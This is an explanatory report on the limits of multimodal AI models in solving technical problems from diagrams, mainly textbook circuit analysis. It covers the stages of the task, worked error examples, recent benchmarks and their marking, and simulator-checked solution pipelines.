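# Capability limits of AI on technical problems that combine diagrams with calculation

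## What a problem with a diagram requires

Many technical problems start from a figure, such as a circuit with one unknown voltage, a beam with its loads drawn in, a measured response curve, a dimensioned machine part, or a Feynman diagram, which physicists translate piece by piece into a formula for a particle process. The solution is an equation, a number or a design. Multimodal AI models, which take both images and text as input, came into general use around 2023, and engineers, scientists and students now give them these problems directly.

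The reliability of an answer is hard to judge from the answer alone. A wrong voltage may come from a misread plus sign, an unsuitable equation, an arithmetic slip, or a current counted in the opposite direction to the question's. A sharper scan or a typed list of components helps with misreading but not with an unsuitable equation, and a calculator helps only with the arithmetic.

### How a model receives an image

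Before a multimodal model processes a figure, software shrinks the image if it exceeds a maximum size and divides it into small patches. A neural network called the encoder converts each patch into a list of numbers. These lists and the words of the question form one long input sequence, from which the model produces its answer piece by piece. Details vary by developer, but in the usual designs nothing in the input labels a dark line as a wire or a small cross as a plus sign. The model has to infer both from patterns it learned in training.

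A model's maximum image size limits how much detail it can read from a technical drawing. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* gives a limit of 2,576 pixels across and 3.75 megapixels in total for Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026. An A1 engineering sheet is 841 mm wide, so at that size each millimetre of paper gets about three pixels, and a minus sign or a junction dot can disappear before the model processes the image. Sharp input is necessary but not sufficient. The same model scored 98.5% on a visual-acuity test from the security company XBOW, up from 54.5% for its predecessor, but only 16.5% on Surge AI's *Chartography*, a test in which professionals ask about the specialised charts they use at work.

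Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A harness is software that gives a model tools, which it can use to crop and enlarge parts of a figure or run code. A model that uses tools over many steps is called an agent. Developers therefore often state whether a model had tools during a test.

### The five demands

*CircuitReason-1k* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,000 circuit problems from university textbooks. It describes solving them as a chain in which each stage depends on the one before, so a mistake at one stage can spoil an otherwise sound derivation. The chain applies to other technical figures with little change, and it has five requirements.

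The model must first read the symbols and values. In a circuit diagram, it must recognize a zigzag as a resistor, read its label as 2 kΩ and not 20 kΩ, and identify which terminal of a source has the plus sign. It must then work out the topology, meaning which parts connect to which, regardless of their position on the page. Two crossing wires join if there is a dot at the crossing, and usually do not if there is none. Engineers record a circuit's topology in a netlist, a text description that lists each component and the points it connects. Plots and mechanical drawings require a similar step, since a curve may belong to either of two axes and a dimension line to any of several edges.

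The third demand is to choose a physical model and write its equations. Little of this is given in the problem, so the solver has to know, or infer from the question, whether to treat an amplifier as ideal or whether a switch has been closed long enough for the currents to settle. The calculation that follows may be a single division or a system of coupled equations in complex numbers.

Finally, the model must report the result in the right units and convention. A convention is an agreed choice about what a result means, such as which direction of current counts as positive. An alternating voltage with a peak of 10 V has an RMS value (root mean square, the steady voltage that would produce the same heating) of 7.07 V, so a model that reports the peak as RMS is 41% too high. Some conventions are not stated in the question. Surge AI describes a chart for sizing the stone apron below a drainage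 outlet, where practising engineers know that the standard practice for a flow below the plotted range is to take the lowest value on the curve.

*A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work more coarsely, into perception, alignment (turning perceived facts into symbols or a program) and reasoning. Perception covers reading and topology, alignment covers the equations, and reasoning covers the calculation. There is no separate stage for reference directions, which is more reasonable for geometry exercises than for engineering problems, where a sign can determine which way a motor turns.

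### A worked example

One example is a small direct-current circuit in which a 12 V source feeds a node through a 2 kΩ resistor, a 6 V source feeds the same node through a 4 kΩ resistor, and another 4 kΩ resistor connects the node to ground. Both sources have their negative terminals at ground. The task is to find the voltage V at the node.

A suitable physical model is Ohm's law together with Kirchhoff's current law, under which the currents into a node equal the currents out of it. With resistances in kilohms, the currents come out in milliamperes:

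(12 − V)/2 + (6 − V)/4 = V/4

Multiplying through by 4 gives 30 − 3V = V, so the node sits at 7.5 V.

Now suppose that a model reads the 6 V source as upside down. The 6 in the equation becomes −6, the next line becomes 18 − 3V = V, and the answer is 4.5 V. The algebra is correct, and the currents pass the usual check that they balance. The 12 V branch delivers 3.75 mA, of which 2.625 mA leaves through the 6 V branch and 1.125 mA through the resistor to ground. Someone who checks the written solution without going back to the figure will find no error.

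A model that overlooks the connection to ground, which is an error of topology, gets 10 V. A model that finds the correct 7.5 V may still fail if the question is about the current in the 6 V branch. That current is 0.375 mA, and it flows from the node into the source because the node is above 6 V. If the arrow in the figure points towards the node, the correct answer is −0.375 mA, and a model that omits the minus sign has made only an error of convention.

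The number alone does not always identify the cause of the error. A model that read both sources correctly but made a sign error in the equation would also answer 4.5 V.

Small error rates compound along the chain. If a model meets each of the five demands 97% of the time, and its failures are independent, it meets all five in about 86% of problems (0.97⁵). To reach 97% overall, it would need about 99.4% on each. Reading alone may involve dozens of steps. At 99% accuracy per symbol, a model would read a 40-symbol figure without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time. Assuming independence is a simplification. A poor scan tends to cause several misreadings in the same figure, which concentrates the failures in fewer problems and makes the overall success rate somewhat higher than multiplying the rates would give. A model that rechecks its work may also recover from a slip. Even so, Yang,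 An and colleagues found that accuracy fell on the problems with the longest chains of dependent steps.

### Separating the causes

Researchers can trace the source of an error by having the model write out what it sees in the figure, then scoring this transcription separately from the answer. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, a study of counting questions about grids and networks, Liu (2026) asked models for the transcription first and the answer second. An error counted as one of reading if the transcription was wrong, and as one of computing if the transcription was exact but the answer was wrong. Liu also graded partly correct transcriptions with F1, a score that falls when the model misses or invents connections.

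The rule tends to attribute too many errors to misreading, since a model can misread a figure and also be unable to do the calculation. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the Google model at the centre of the study, made 29 errors that came with a faulty transcription, and it failed on all 29 again when it received the correct contents as text. A model may also transcribe the same drawing differently when the question changes. The transcriptions in the model's programs agreed across questions for only 95 of 153 images, so Liu scored the transcription in every response.

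The text control gives the model the same problem with the figure's contents stated correctly in words or data, so that reading errors cannot occur. For the circuit above, the control would be a five-line netlist that includes the polarity of each source. A model that regularly answers 7.5 V from the netlist and 4.5 V from the figure is misreading the figure. A single pair of answers is weaker evidence, because the same model's answers can vary between runs. The control can also introduce bias, because whoever writes the netlist decides which marks on the page matter and may settle a question of convention for the model.

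Researchers also test problems by removing the figure and putting nothing in its place, a check that is easy to confuse with a text control. If a solver can still answer, the wording reveals the circuit and the problem does not test reading the diagram. Yang, An and colleagues used this check while assembling their collection. They also showed an independent verifier each question with two similar diagrams, and the verifier had to pick the one that belonged to the question.

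Stage-wise scoring marks each step of a solution separately, much as a teacher gives partial credit. The solution with the reversed source would lose the mark for reading the diagram but keep the marks for the equation and arithmetic, provided the marker carries the wrong value forward. This requires a reference solution with intermediate steps and someone competent to judge each line. Yang, Wu and colleagues distinguish this marking of the process from executable checks, in which a researcher runs a program or a formal solver on the model's output. Liu used such a check, extracting the network that a model had written into its program and solving it again with reliable code. If that gives the right count, the model read the diagram well enough and the error is in its own computation.

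All of these methods assess what the model writes. A written derivation may not match the process inside the model that led to the answer, so a mark for a correct step is evidence about the solution more than about the model's inner workings. The quality of the solution usually matters more to someone who wants to use it.

### Marking the answer

Whole numbers allow the strictest marking, exact match. Liu accepted only the exact integer and counted responses that software could not parse as wrong. Calculated quantities need some tolerance for rounding. Yang, An and colleagues accept a numerical answer x against a reference value y when

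|x − y| ≤ max(a, r·|y|)

where a is a fixed margin and r a proportion of the reference value. With a margin of 0.01 V and a proportion of 1%, to take an example, any answer between 7.425 V and 7.575 V would pass for the node voltage above. The fixed margin is there for values near zero, where 1% of the reference shrinks to almost nothing.

A uniform percentage tolerance works less well for values read from a chart, because some charts can be read more precisely than others. At Surge AI, the expert who wrote each question sets the range of acceptable answers. For a wind speed read from a contour map, an expert may accept anything from 140 to 150 mph. For the median height of a four-year-old girl on a growth chart, the answer is 100.5 cm and the acceptable range is only 100 to 101 cm.

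Many technical answers, however, are not single numbers. In CircuitReason-1k, only 18 of 1,000 are, while 569 consist of several labelled fields and 281 keep the textbook's own wording. Two correct formulas can also look quite different. Researchers often mark such answers with an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's answers. These judges have systematic biases, and one that cannot solve the problem may accept a fluent wrong answer. Yang, An and colleagues therefore apply fixed rules wherever the form of the answer allows it. For the rest, they use a panel of models that vote without being shown which system wrote the answer. They keep missing responses in the total, so a system cannot improve its score by failing to reply.

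### The models of December 2026

The strongest public multimodal models in December 2026 are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 (versions include Astra and Sol), Google's Gemini 4 (versions include Argon, Carbon and Neon) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Models of this class have little room left to improve on the two general figure tests that developers used to quote most.

MMMU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions with images from 30 academic disciplines. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* lists independently measured scores of 89% for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon and 88% for Gemini 4 Argon. In August 2026 Alibaba published scores of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 82.3% for its own Qwen3.8-Max and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5 (reproduced by LLM Reference). CharXiv uses charts from scientific papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 88.7% on the benchmark's reasoning questions in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE,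 2025). Surge AI later put the leading models at around 90% on CharXiv, and suspects that many of the remaining misses on such chart tests come from mistakes in the answer keys.

These scores are a generous starting point, because multiple-choice options already give the units and signs. Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, may also inflate them. According to *Section 6*, a set of notes on the evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro because it could not rule out contamination. Neither MMMU-Pro nor CharXiv appears in the more recent tables that Google DeepMind publishes for Gemini 4, in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* or in OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

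Google DeepMind and Anthropic report Chartography scores instead, which are lower and have risen steeply. In the table below, the earlier scores come from Surge AI's leaderboard, and the later ones from Google DeepMind (for GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon) and Anthropic (for Claude Fable 5.2, without tools).

| Developer | Earlier model | Chartography | Later model | Chartography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
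| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | GPT-6.2 Sol | 75.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.1% | Gemini 4 Neon | 73.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 34.8% | Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% |

The order of the three later models means little, because Claude Opus 5.5 scores 66.3% in Google DeepMind's table and 64.4% in Anthropic's, a difference larger than the gap between first and third place.

The gap between earlier and later models matters much more, because many published diagram tests used earlier models. Yang, An and colleagues published their circuit results, with 84.8% for the best system, in August 2026, a month before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Liu's study dates from November 2026, but its main model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores 40.9% on Chartography. A failure in such a test suggests what to check in a newer model, but only retesting can establish how often the newer model fails.

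## Circuit problems from university textbooks

Textbook circuit problems make all five demands at once, from reading symbols to reporting a result with the right sign, and they usually come with a worked solution. Two recent collections use them. CircuitReason-1k consists of whole problems from books and scores only the final answer. CircuitSense combines textbook problems with thousands of computer-generated circuits that appear in no textbook, and it gives separate scores for recognising a circuit and for deriving its equations.

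### Collecting and marking 1,000 problems

Yang and colleagues drew CircuitReason-1k from 27 textbooks, problem collections and accompanying solutions, in English and Chinese. Software extracted text, formulas and figures from 18,576 pages, which yielded 4,039 candidate problems and 5,053 candidate figures.

Matching problems to figures takes some care, because a page may show several similar circuits and a problem may refer to a figure on the next page. The search covered the page where the problem begins and the pages on either side, and went one page further only if the text named a figure not yet found. A figure number in the text determined the match, even when another circuit was closer to the problem. The team then re-cropped each figure from the original PDF at about 340 dots per inch to keep junction dots and polarity marks legible.

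The team checked that the questions depend on their figures, so the collection should contain few problems that a model can solve without the figure. A separate solver also attempted each problem from the figure and question alone. When it failed, the team checked the source pages but kept the problem, because dropping it would have biased the collection towards problems that current models can already solve.

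The fixed rules grade 585 of the problems. The other 415 go to the panel of LLM judges, which needs at least three valid votes and a strict majority to accept an answer. There is no partial credit, so every quantity the question asks for must be right. In an audit of 420 decisions, two LLM checkers and the rules agreed on 398, and a direct recheck upheld the rules in the other 22. At least one LLM checker was therefore wrong in about 5% of the decisions, and the 415 problems with less regular answers depend on similar LLM judges.

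### Results for nine models

The scores below are percentages from August 2026. The three middle columns group the problems by the length of the reasoning they require.

| Model | Direct (239) | Multi-step (429) | Long (332) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 85.4 | 88.1 | 80.1 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77.0 | 89.5 | 82.8 | 84.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 83.7 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3 | 87.7 | 80.4 | 82.3 |
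| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8 | 69.5 | 59.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 63.2 | 69.5 | 57.5 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.1 | 49.4 | 40.7 | 43.8 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 15.9 | 20.3 | 14.2 | 17.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 6.3 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.3 |

Only eight problems separate the top three models, too few to rank them. Two of the three, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6, are open models that anyone can download. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored highest here, did far worse on the professional charts in Chartography, so a high score on textbook circuits is weak evidence of skill with other technical figures. Some of the circuit problems may also have been in the models' training data.

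### Whether long chains are the bottleneck

Yang and colleagues call long chains of dependent steps a stable bottleneck, based on the finding that all nine models score between 2.1 and 11.9 points lower on problems in the long category than on those in the multi-step category. They set no limit of their own on answer length, so truncation is unlikely to explain the drop.

Scores on direct problems do not fit the claim that the length of the derivation matters most. These problems need only a short derivation from one part of the figure, so under that claim they should be the easiest. Yet all nine models score lower on them than on multi-step problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-8B also score lower on them than on long problems. Average accuracy across the nine models is 56% on direct problems, 63% on multi-step problems and 56% on long ones. GPT-5.6-sol comes closest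 to the predicted pattern, but even its direct score is slightly below its multi-step score.

The long problems are harder than the multi-step ones, but not necessarily because of their length. A problem also counts as long if it has several coupled quantities or an outcome that depends on a convention. Under all-or-nothing marking, extra quantities alone lower the score because each is another chance to fail.

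The direct problems may depend on a single visual detail, or more of them may have answers in the textbook's own wording, which are harder to mark. Yang and colleagues do not publish scores broken down by both length and answer type, so their results cannot confirm either explanation. A cleaner test would add solution steps while keeping the circuit the same.

A smaller study suggests that the weakness on short problems extends beyond this collection. In *Systematic and Quantitative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Electrical Circuit Analysis*, Opara, Guo and Chen (2026) rated three 2025 models' answers to 360 problems from a standard textbook by Nilsson and Riedel, scoring up to six skills from 1 to 4. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1 all did best in the chapters on transforms and filters, averaging 3.91, 3.93 and 3.85 respectively. In the first four chapters, which cover basics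 such as Ohm's law and resistors in parallel, Gemini and Grok had their lowest averages, 3.70 and 2.68, while GPT-5 dropped only slightly, to 3.84.

Opara and colleagues infer that models handle rule-based procedures better than physical intuition. Their ratings were also lower for the steps after reading the diagram. GPT-5 averaged 3.93 for reading diagrams, 3.77 for analysing the circuit's configuration and 3.73 for calculation. However, one person did all the rating, and differences this small could reflect that person's habits.

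### Three examples of error

Yang and colleagues illustrate three recurring kinds of error with one problem each. They do not report how often each kind occurs.

One problem asks for the current flowing down through a 2 Ω resistor shared by two parts of the circuit. The correct answer is 3 A, but the answer given was 1 A, an intermediate result. This is an easy mistake in mesh analysis, a method that assigns a current to every closed loop. A resistor on the border between two loops carries both loop currents, so currents of 1 A and 2 A in the same direction add up to 3 A. A solver that stops at the first loop current may have set up and solved every equation correctly without finding the total current through the resistor.

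The second example is about convention. The correct power was 12.5 W, and the answer was 25 W because a factor of one half had gone missing. A simple circuit with the same numbers is an alternating voltage with a peak of 10 V across a 4 Ω resistor. The power at any instant is the square of the voltage divided by the resistance:

p(t) = (10² / 4) · cos²(ωt) = 25 · cos²(ωt) watts

Over a full cycle, cos² averages one half, so the average power is 12.5 W. The RMS voltage of 7.07 V already includes this factor of one half, so 7.07²/4 also gives 12.5 W. Mistakenly putting the peak voltage into the RMS formula gives 25 W.

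This error is hard to notice because 25 W has the right unit, is a plausible size, and is a real quantity in the same circuit, the highest power that the resistor reaches during the cycle. Because power depends on the square of the voltage, the error doubles the result. An engineer who used the 25 W figure would choose a larger resistor than necessary. The opposite error, halving a result that already used RMS values, would give 6.25 W, and a resistor chosen by that figure would overheat.

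Such slips do not seem to be the main problem for the leading models. GPT-5.6-sol scored 83.4% on alternating-current problems and 86.9% on direct-current ones, and Kimi-K2.6 scored 84.1% and 85.0%. The larger InternVL model's score, by contrast, dropped from 28.6% to 6.8%.

The last example is an unfinished solution to a problem that required three outputs. It omitted the final effect of loading, which is the change in a circuit's output when something draws current from it. For example, two 1 kΩ resistors in series across 10 V give 5 V at their midpoint, but connecting another 1 kΩ resistor from the midpoint to ground lowers the voltage to 3.33 V. A model that stops at 5 V has correctly solved the original circuit but hasn't accounted for the added resistor.

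### Recognising a circuit and deriving its equations

These examples show errors that arise after a model has read much of the figure correctly, but CircuitReason-1k has no text control to measure how common such errors are. Akbari, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *CircuitSense*, tried to separate reading from derivation. They presented the work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. Of its 8,006 problems, 806 test perception, 7,043 analysis and 157 design. (The text of the paper gives 890 for perception, but only 806 fits the total.)

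The analysis problems include 5,020 circuits and block diagrams from a generator. It places components on a grid, discards invalid circuits and computes the correct formula with Lcapy, a program for symbolic circuit analysis. Many of these problems ask for a transfer function, the ratio of output to input as a formula in the complex frequency s. For a resistor R followed by a capacitor C to ground, the capacitor acts as an impedance of 1/(sC), and the voltage-divider rule gives

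H(s) = (1/(sC)) / (R + 1/(sC)) = 1/(RCs + 1)

Software checks whether a model's formula is algebraically equivalent to the reference, so a different arrangement of the same terms still counts.

The table gives percentages for the four commercial models, all from 2024 or 2025 and all since replaced.

| Model | Detecting components | Identifying connections | Textbook, multiple choice | Textbook, open answer | Generated circuits |
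|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 80.7 | 70.3 | 19.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 88 | 69.7 | 34.8 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 70 | 45.1 | 22.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90 | 24 | 36.5 | 32.1 | 3.8 |

Akbari and colleagues conclude that commercial models exceed 85% on perception and that their weakness is in the mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows a large gap between the two. However, GPT-4o mini does not fit the description at all, and GPT-4o identified the connections correctly in only 70% of cases.

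Models did worse on generated circuits than on textbook problems, which the paper attributes to memorised solutions. But the generated problems also require a formula that represents every component with a symbol, and a cap of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) on each response could cut off a long derivation.

Some of the marking also depends on an unstated convention. In one published example, Gemini was asked to find the voltage at a node in a circuit with one source and seven resistors. Four of the resistors carry no current because they sit in a dead end or in a loop that touches the rest of the circuit at a single point. That leaves R1, R5 and R6 in series with the source V1. Gemini simplified the circuit this way and answered V1·(R5 + R6)/(R1 + R5 + R6). The reference answer is the same expression divided by s.

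The extra 1/s appears if V1 is a constant voltage that switches on at time zero, because the Laplace transform, which turns functions of time into functions of s, converts a constant V1 into V1/s. Gemini used V1 for the transformed source. Its reading of the diagram, topology and algebra were right, but the equivalence test counts the answer as wrong. In a second published example, with an operational amplifier, another model's answer differs from the reference only by the same factor. In a third, Gemini made a real error by setting a node to the full source voltage, although an inductor and a resistor lie between the node and the source. It is unknown how many of the low scores come from the missing 1/s.

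To locate the failures, Akbari and colleagues divided each of 100 derivations by Gemini 2.5 Pro into six steps. Gemini identified the components in 97% of the derivations and assigned the right impedances in 95%. Only 8% contained a correct impedance at the output, which the researchers call the main bottleneck, yet 55% ended in a correct transfer function. Gemini must often have reached the answer another way, for instance by writing equations for the node voltages, which do not require that impedance. Scoring each step against one fixed method can therefore count a valid alternative as a mistake.

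A comparison of block diagrams better isolates the effect of algebra. Akbari and colleagues labelled the blocks either with simple names such as G1 or with full expressions such as 10/(s + 5). Claude Sonnet 4 scored 28.5% with names and 7.9% with expressions, so the added algebra eliminated most of its correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped only three points, from 39.0% to 36.0%, so most of its failures must have another cause. GPT-4o did better with the full expressions, although the paper states that every model did worse.

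The results also only weakly support the link that the paper draws between derivation and design. Gemini did best at both, scoring 36% on designing detailed schematics and 67% on designs made of functional blocks. But GPT-4o mini scored 31% on schematics, compared with 11% for GPT-4o, despite deriving slightly fewer equations correctly.

### Newer models on the generated problems

In July 2026, Xiao, Li and colleagues corrected inaccurate reference answers for the 5,020 generated problems and tested models on them again (*AutoVSR*). Working directly from the figure, Gemini 3 Flash found 23.4% of the transfer functions, GPT-5 mini found 10.5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 found 9.7%.

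Xiao and colleagues then split the work between the model and software. The model translates the figure into a netlist, or for block diagrams into a graph of signal paths. Software checks that the result is solvable and returns any errors to the model, which gets up to three attempts. The model then plans the solution, and symbolic-algebra tools carry it out. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose to 82.9% with this method, but fell back to 20.5% when the researchers removed only the algebra tools. The netlist therefore helped little when the model still had to do the algebra itself, which indicates that most of the original failures occurred after the model had read the figure.

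That conclusion holds for the test's harsh conditions, in which the models ran with minimal reasoning and the same 4,096-token limit. Spelling out the steps of circuit analysis in the prompt was enough to raise Gemini 3 Flash's score from 23.4% to 40.9%. On about 100 harder cases, Gemini 3 Flash with the special tools reached 89.3%, while stronger models without them reached 52.4% (Gemini 3 Pro), 45.6% (GPT-5) and 26.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

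The second group of problems, on circuits' response over time, shows an even larger jump, from 2.9% to 85.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. This jump is weaker evidence about mathematical ability because the tools include Lcapy, which produced the original reference answers. A model that uses the tools therefore follows Lcapy's conventions automatically, including the 1/s. Transfer functions are less affected because they are ratios, so a factor common to input and output cancels.

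None of these studies includes GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. The most recent full solution scores are the August results for CircuitReason-1k, which come from models that could reason at length. They are a better guide to current performance on ordinary coursework than the 19% from CircuitSense, which an older model scored on an unusual task under a tight limit.

### Connections in denser schematics

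Earlier evidence on whether images reduce accuracy was mixed. *MMCircuitEval* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on text and image questions from a set of 3,614 on circuit design. Most models scored lower on questions with images, but GPT-4V scored 73.6 with images and 66.5 without. The text and image questions were different, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of images.

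A September 2026 test gives more reason to doubt that models have mastered reading circuit diagrams. *Circuit-MLLM* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) built its questions from a pool of 12,000 schematics in public datasets. GPT-5.1 named a component's type correctly 96.5% of the time, but it counted all the components correctly in only 43.6% of cases. When it had to list everything connected to a given component, the list was exactly right 30.2% of the time. Its F1 score of 76.1% shows that many of the wrong lists were partly right, but a partly right list is of little use in a calculation because one missing connection can change every voltage in the circuit.

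The density of the drawings explains at least part of the contrast with CircuitSense, whose generated circuits have at most 12 to 15 components. In the newer test, GPT-4o gave a complete list for 62.6% of the easy cases, which have small circuits and short lists, but for only 13.4% of the hard ones. Even a model that Deng and colleagues trained to follow wires did so for at most 28.5% of the hard cases.

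Enlarging part of the drawing did not reliably help either. When GPT-4o cropped the drawing to the region that seemed relevant before answering, its accuracy on easy questions about whether components connect fell from 78.0% to 68.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to crops that cut through wires. Someone who sends a model a section of a large schematic should therefore include the full length of every relevant wire, or list the connections in text.

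## Correcting circuit solutions with a detector and a simulator

A plus sign or an arrow on or beside a source's symbol shows its polarity, so a close-up of the source is enough to read the polarity, even though cropping a schematic can hide its connections. In *Enhancing Large Language Models for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving*, Chen, Sun and Zhang (2025) used such close-ups and a circuit simulator to correct Gemini 2.5 Pro. The simulator computes voltages and currents without relying on the model's algebra.

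Chen and colleagues took their 83 problems from an undergraduate course at the Georgia Institute of Technology and from a single textbook, by Svoboda and Dorf. Given only the question and the diagram, Gemini solved 66 of them (79.5%). The researchers had reworded four questions to spell out a current's path or a switch's behaviour, because Gemini kept misreading these in the figure. The scores therefore slightly overstate how well Gemini reads diagrams.

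### Two main kinds of failure

Of the 17 problems that Gemini failed, six involved a source with reversed polarity and five a current in the wrong direction. Two involved wrong connections and five other errors of analysis. (One problem had two causes.)

Reversed polarity is clearly a reading error. Errors in current direction are harder to classify. The paper's abstract counts them as reasoning errors, but the body describes Gemini misreading the arrows of labelled currents, and part of the remedy is a prompt to read those arrows more carefully. A model can also read an arrow correctly and lose track of the direction later. For example, it may note that a loop current runs anticlockwise and then give it the wrong direction in one of the branches it passes through.

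### From the figure to a checked answer

Gemini first describes the whole circuit, including its components, values, connections and polarities. For each labelled current, it must state which way the arrow points and trace the path from one node through a component to the next node.

Software then locates the sources. Independent sources, which have a fixed value or waveform, appear as circles in the textbook, but so do switch terminals. Chen and colleagues therefore trained an object detector, a neural network that draws boxes around particular items in an image, on about 3,000 circuit drawings. It found all 75 independent voltage sources and 33 of the 34 independent current sources in the textbook diagrams. Dependent sources, whose value follows a voltage or current elsewhere in the circuit, are the only diamond-shaped symbols in these diagrams, so a short image-processing script finds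 them by looking for four-sided outlines with nearly equal sides.

The software crops each source, and Gemini reads its polarity again from the crop. If the two readings differ, the one from the crop replaces the one in the description.

Gemini then uses the corrected description to solve the problem in the ordinary way and to write a netlist for ngspice, an open-source circuit simulator. It also turns its solution into a short program that calculates values at the same points in time as the simulation, so that the two can be compared. The system accepts the solution if the values agree over the last 5% of the points, because some circuits take time to settle in the simulation. It could therefore accept a solution with the right final value but the wrong rate of change, although this did not happen on these problems.

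If the values disagree, Gemini solves the problem again and writes a new netlist. A person then proofreads the problem's circuit description and, if the answers still differ, comments on the written solution.

The simulator can check only 66 of the 83 problems. The other 17 include nine without a circuit diagram and several whose answer is a formula in unspecified component values. Gemini solved all 17 correctly in this experiment.

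### The gain from each addition

| Set-up | Solved (of 83) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 66 | 79.5% |
| Plus source detection and reading prompts | 71 | 85.5% |
| Plus simulator check and second attempt | 76 | 91.6% |
| Plus a person's corrections to circuit descriptions | 77 | 92.8% |
| Plus a person's comments on solutions | 81 | 97.6% |

(The paper gives 93.98% in the fourth row, which would be 78 problems, but its list of failures leaves 77.) The 97.6% in the abstract includes human help, and the automatic part of the system reached 91.6%.

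The close-ups eliminated the polarity errors, but the prompt about current directions did not eliminate direction errors. Wrong directions had contributed to five failures before the changes, and they contributed to nine of the 12 that remained after the first attempt with the new reading steps. Reviewers judged 64 of the 66 circuit descriptions fully correct, so most of these nine errors must have arisen after Gemini had read the figure. Gemini corrected five of them when it tried again and the other four when a person pointed out the mistake.

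No individual step in the table improves the result by more than the variation between runs. Gemini alone solved 51 of the 66 problems that suit the simulator in its first run, but only 46 in a later run. There is much stronger evidence for the combined improvement, since the full procedure solved 19 problems that Gemini alone failed in the later run and failed only one that it solved.

The procedure is more accurate than a single prompt, but it is also slower and more expensive. Averaged over printed and hand-drawn versions of the problems, it took about five and a half minutes and cost 46 cents per problem, excluding the human work. A single prompt took one and a half minutes and cost 12 cents.

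The full procedure failed on two problems. One required three simultaneous equations in complex numbers, which Gemini could not solve correctly even with a person's comments. In the other, the error began with a misread circuit.

### When the simulator confirms a wrong answer

The simulator check flagged 11 of the 12 wrong answers from the first attempt. It missed the twelfth, a misread circuit, because the solution and the netlist came from the same faulty description. The reversed 6 V source in the opening example would cause the same problem. Gemini would calculate 4.5 V and put the reversed source in the netlist, so ngspice would also return 4.5 V.

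Not every misreading goes undetected in this way. In a revised version of the study, Chen and colleagues redrew the 66 circuits by hand in four styles. Gemini described 40 of the 264 drawings incorrectly, but only 11 ended with a matching pair of wrong answers. An unclear description may lead to different circuits in the solution and the netlist, and a person can investigate the resulting disagreement. Some of the other misreadings may not have affected the quantity being calculated. Final accuracy on the hand-drawn circuits was between 89% and 92% with human help, compared with 61% to 71% for Gemini alone.

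The weakness was clearer on problems from a second textbook, by Irwin and Nelms, which places current arrows inside the wires instead of next to them and draws components in more varied colours. On 43 of its problems, Gemini alone scored 58.1% and the full procedure 83.7%. In all seven remaining failures, about one problem in six, the circuit was misread but the solution and the simulation agreed, so the wrong answer passed the check.

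A match between the algebra and the simulation is good evidence that the model solved the circuit it described. Checking that this is the circuit in the figure requires a separate comparison. Chen and colleagues propose turning the netlist back into a drawing so that a person can compare it with the original.

### Sign errors without a picture

If models can make direction errors after reading a figure correctly, they should also make them when there is no figure. *CircuChain* (Ravishankara, February 2026) tested this by describing circuits only in text. It has ten versions of each of five standard circuit types. Models must solve each version twice, once with loop currents as the unknowns (mesh analysis) and once with node voltages (nodal analysis), for a total of 100 tasks per model.

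Every prompt states the conventions. Loop currents run clockwise unless the problem says otherwise, voltages are relative to ground, and a current that enters a resistor at its plus terminal causes a positive voltage drop. A task typically asks for three loop currents and two node voltages, and all of them must be right, including their signs. The reference answers come from ngspice and a separate program, whose results had to agree.

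Just under half of the tasks are traps, in which source values, source orientations or extreme resistances make the correct answer look unusual. For example, if the stronger source is on the right of a circuit, it may push current anticlockwise, which makes the clockwise loop current negative. A model biased towards positive answers may then drop the minus sign.

GPT-5 used the reference answers to assign each failure a single cause. Convention errors are answers with the right magnitude but the wrong sign, or solutions that use the wrong method. The remaining failures are competence errors, such as wrong equations, arithmetic slips or invented components. All figures below are percentages.

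| Model | Correct | Convention errors | Competence errors | Correct, ordinary tasks | Correct, traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66 | 34 | 0 | 69.2 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65 | 7 | 28 | 61.5 | 68.8 |
| o4-mini | 57 | 31 | 12 | 57.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1 | 89 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 1 | 96 | 3.8 | 2.1 |

By this count, GPT-5 got a third of the tasks wrong without making a mistake in the physics or the arithmetic. The tasks had no images, so image quality did not cause the errors. The exact split between failures of convention and failures of competence is less certain, because GPT-5 classified its own failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reclassified 50 of them and agreed on this distinction in 80% of cases.

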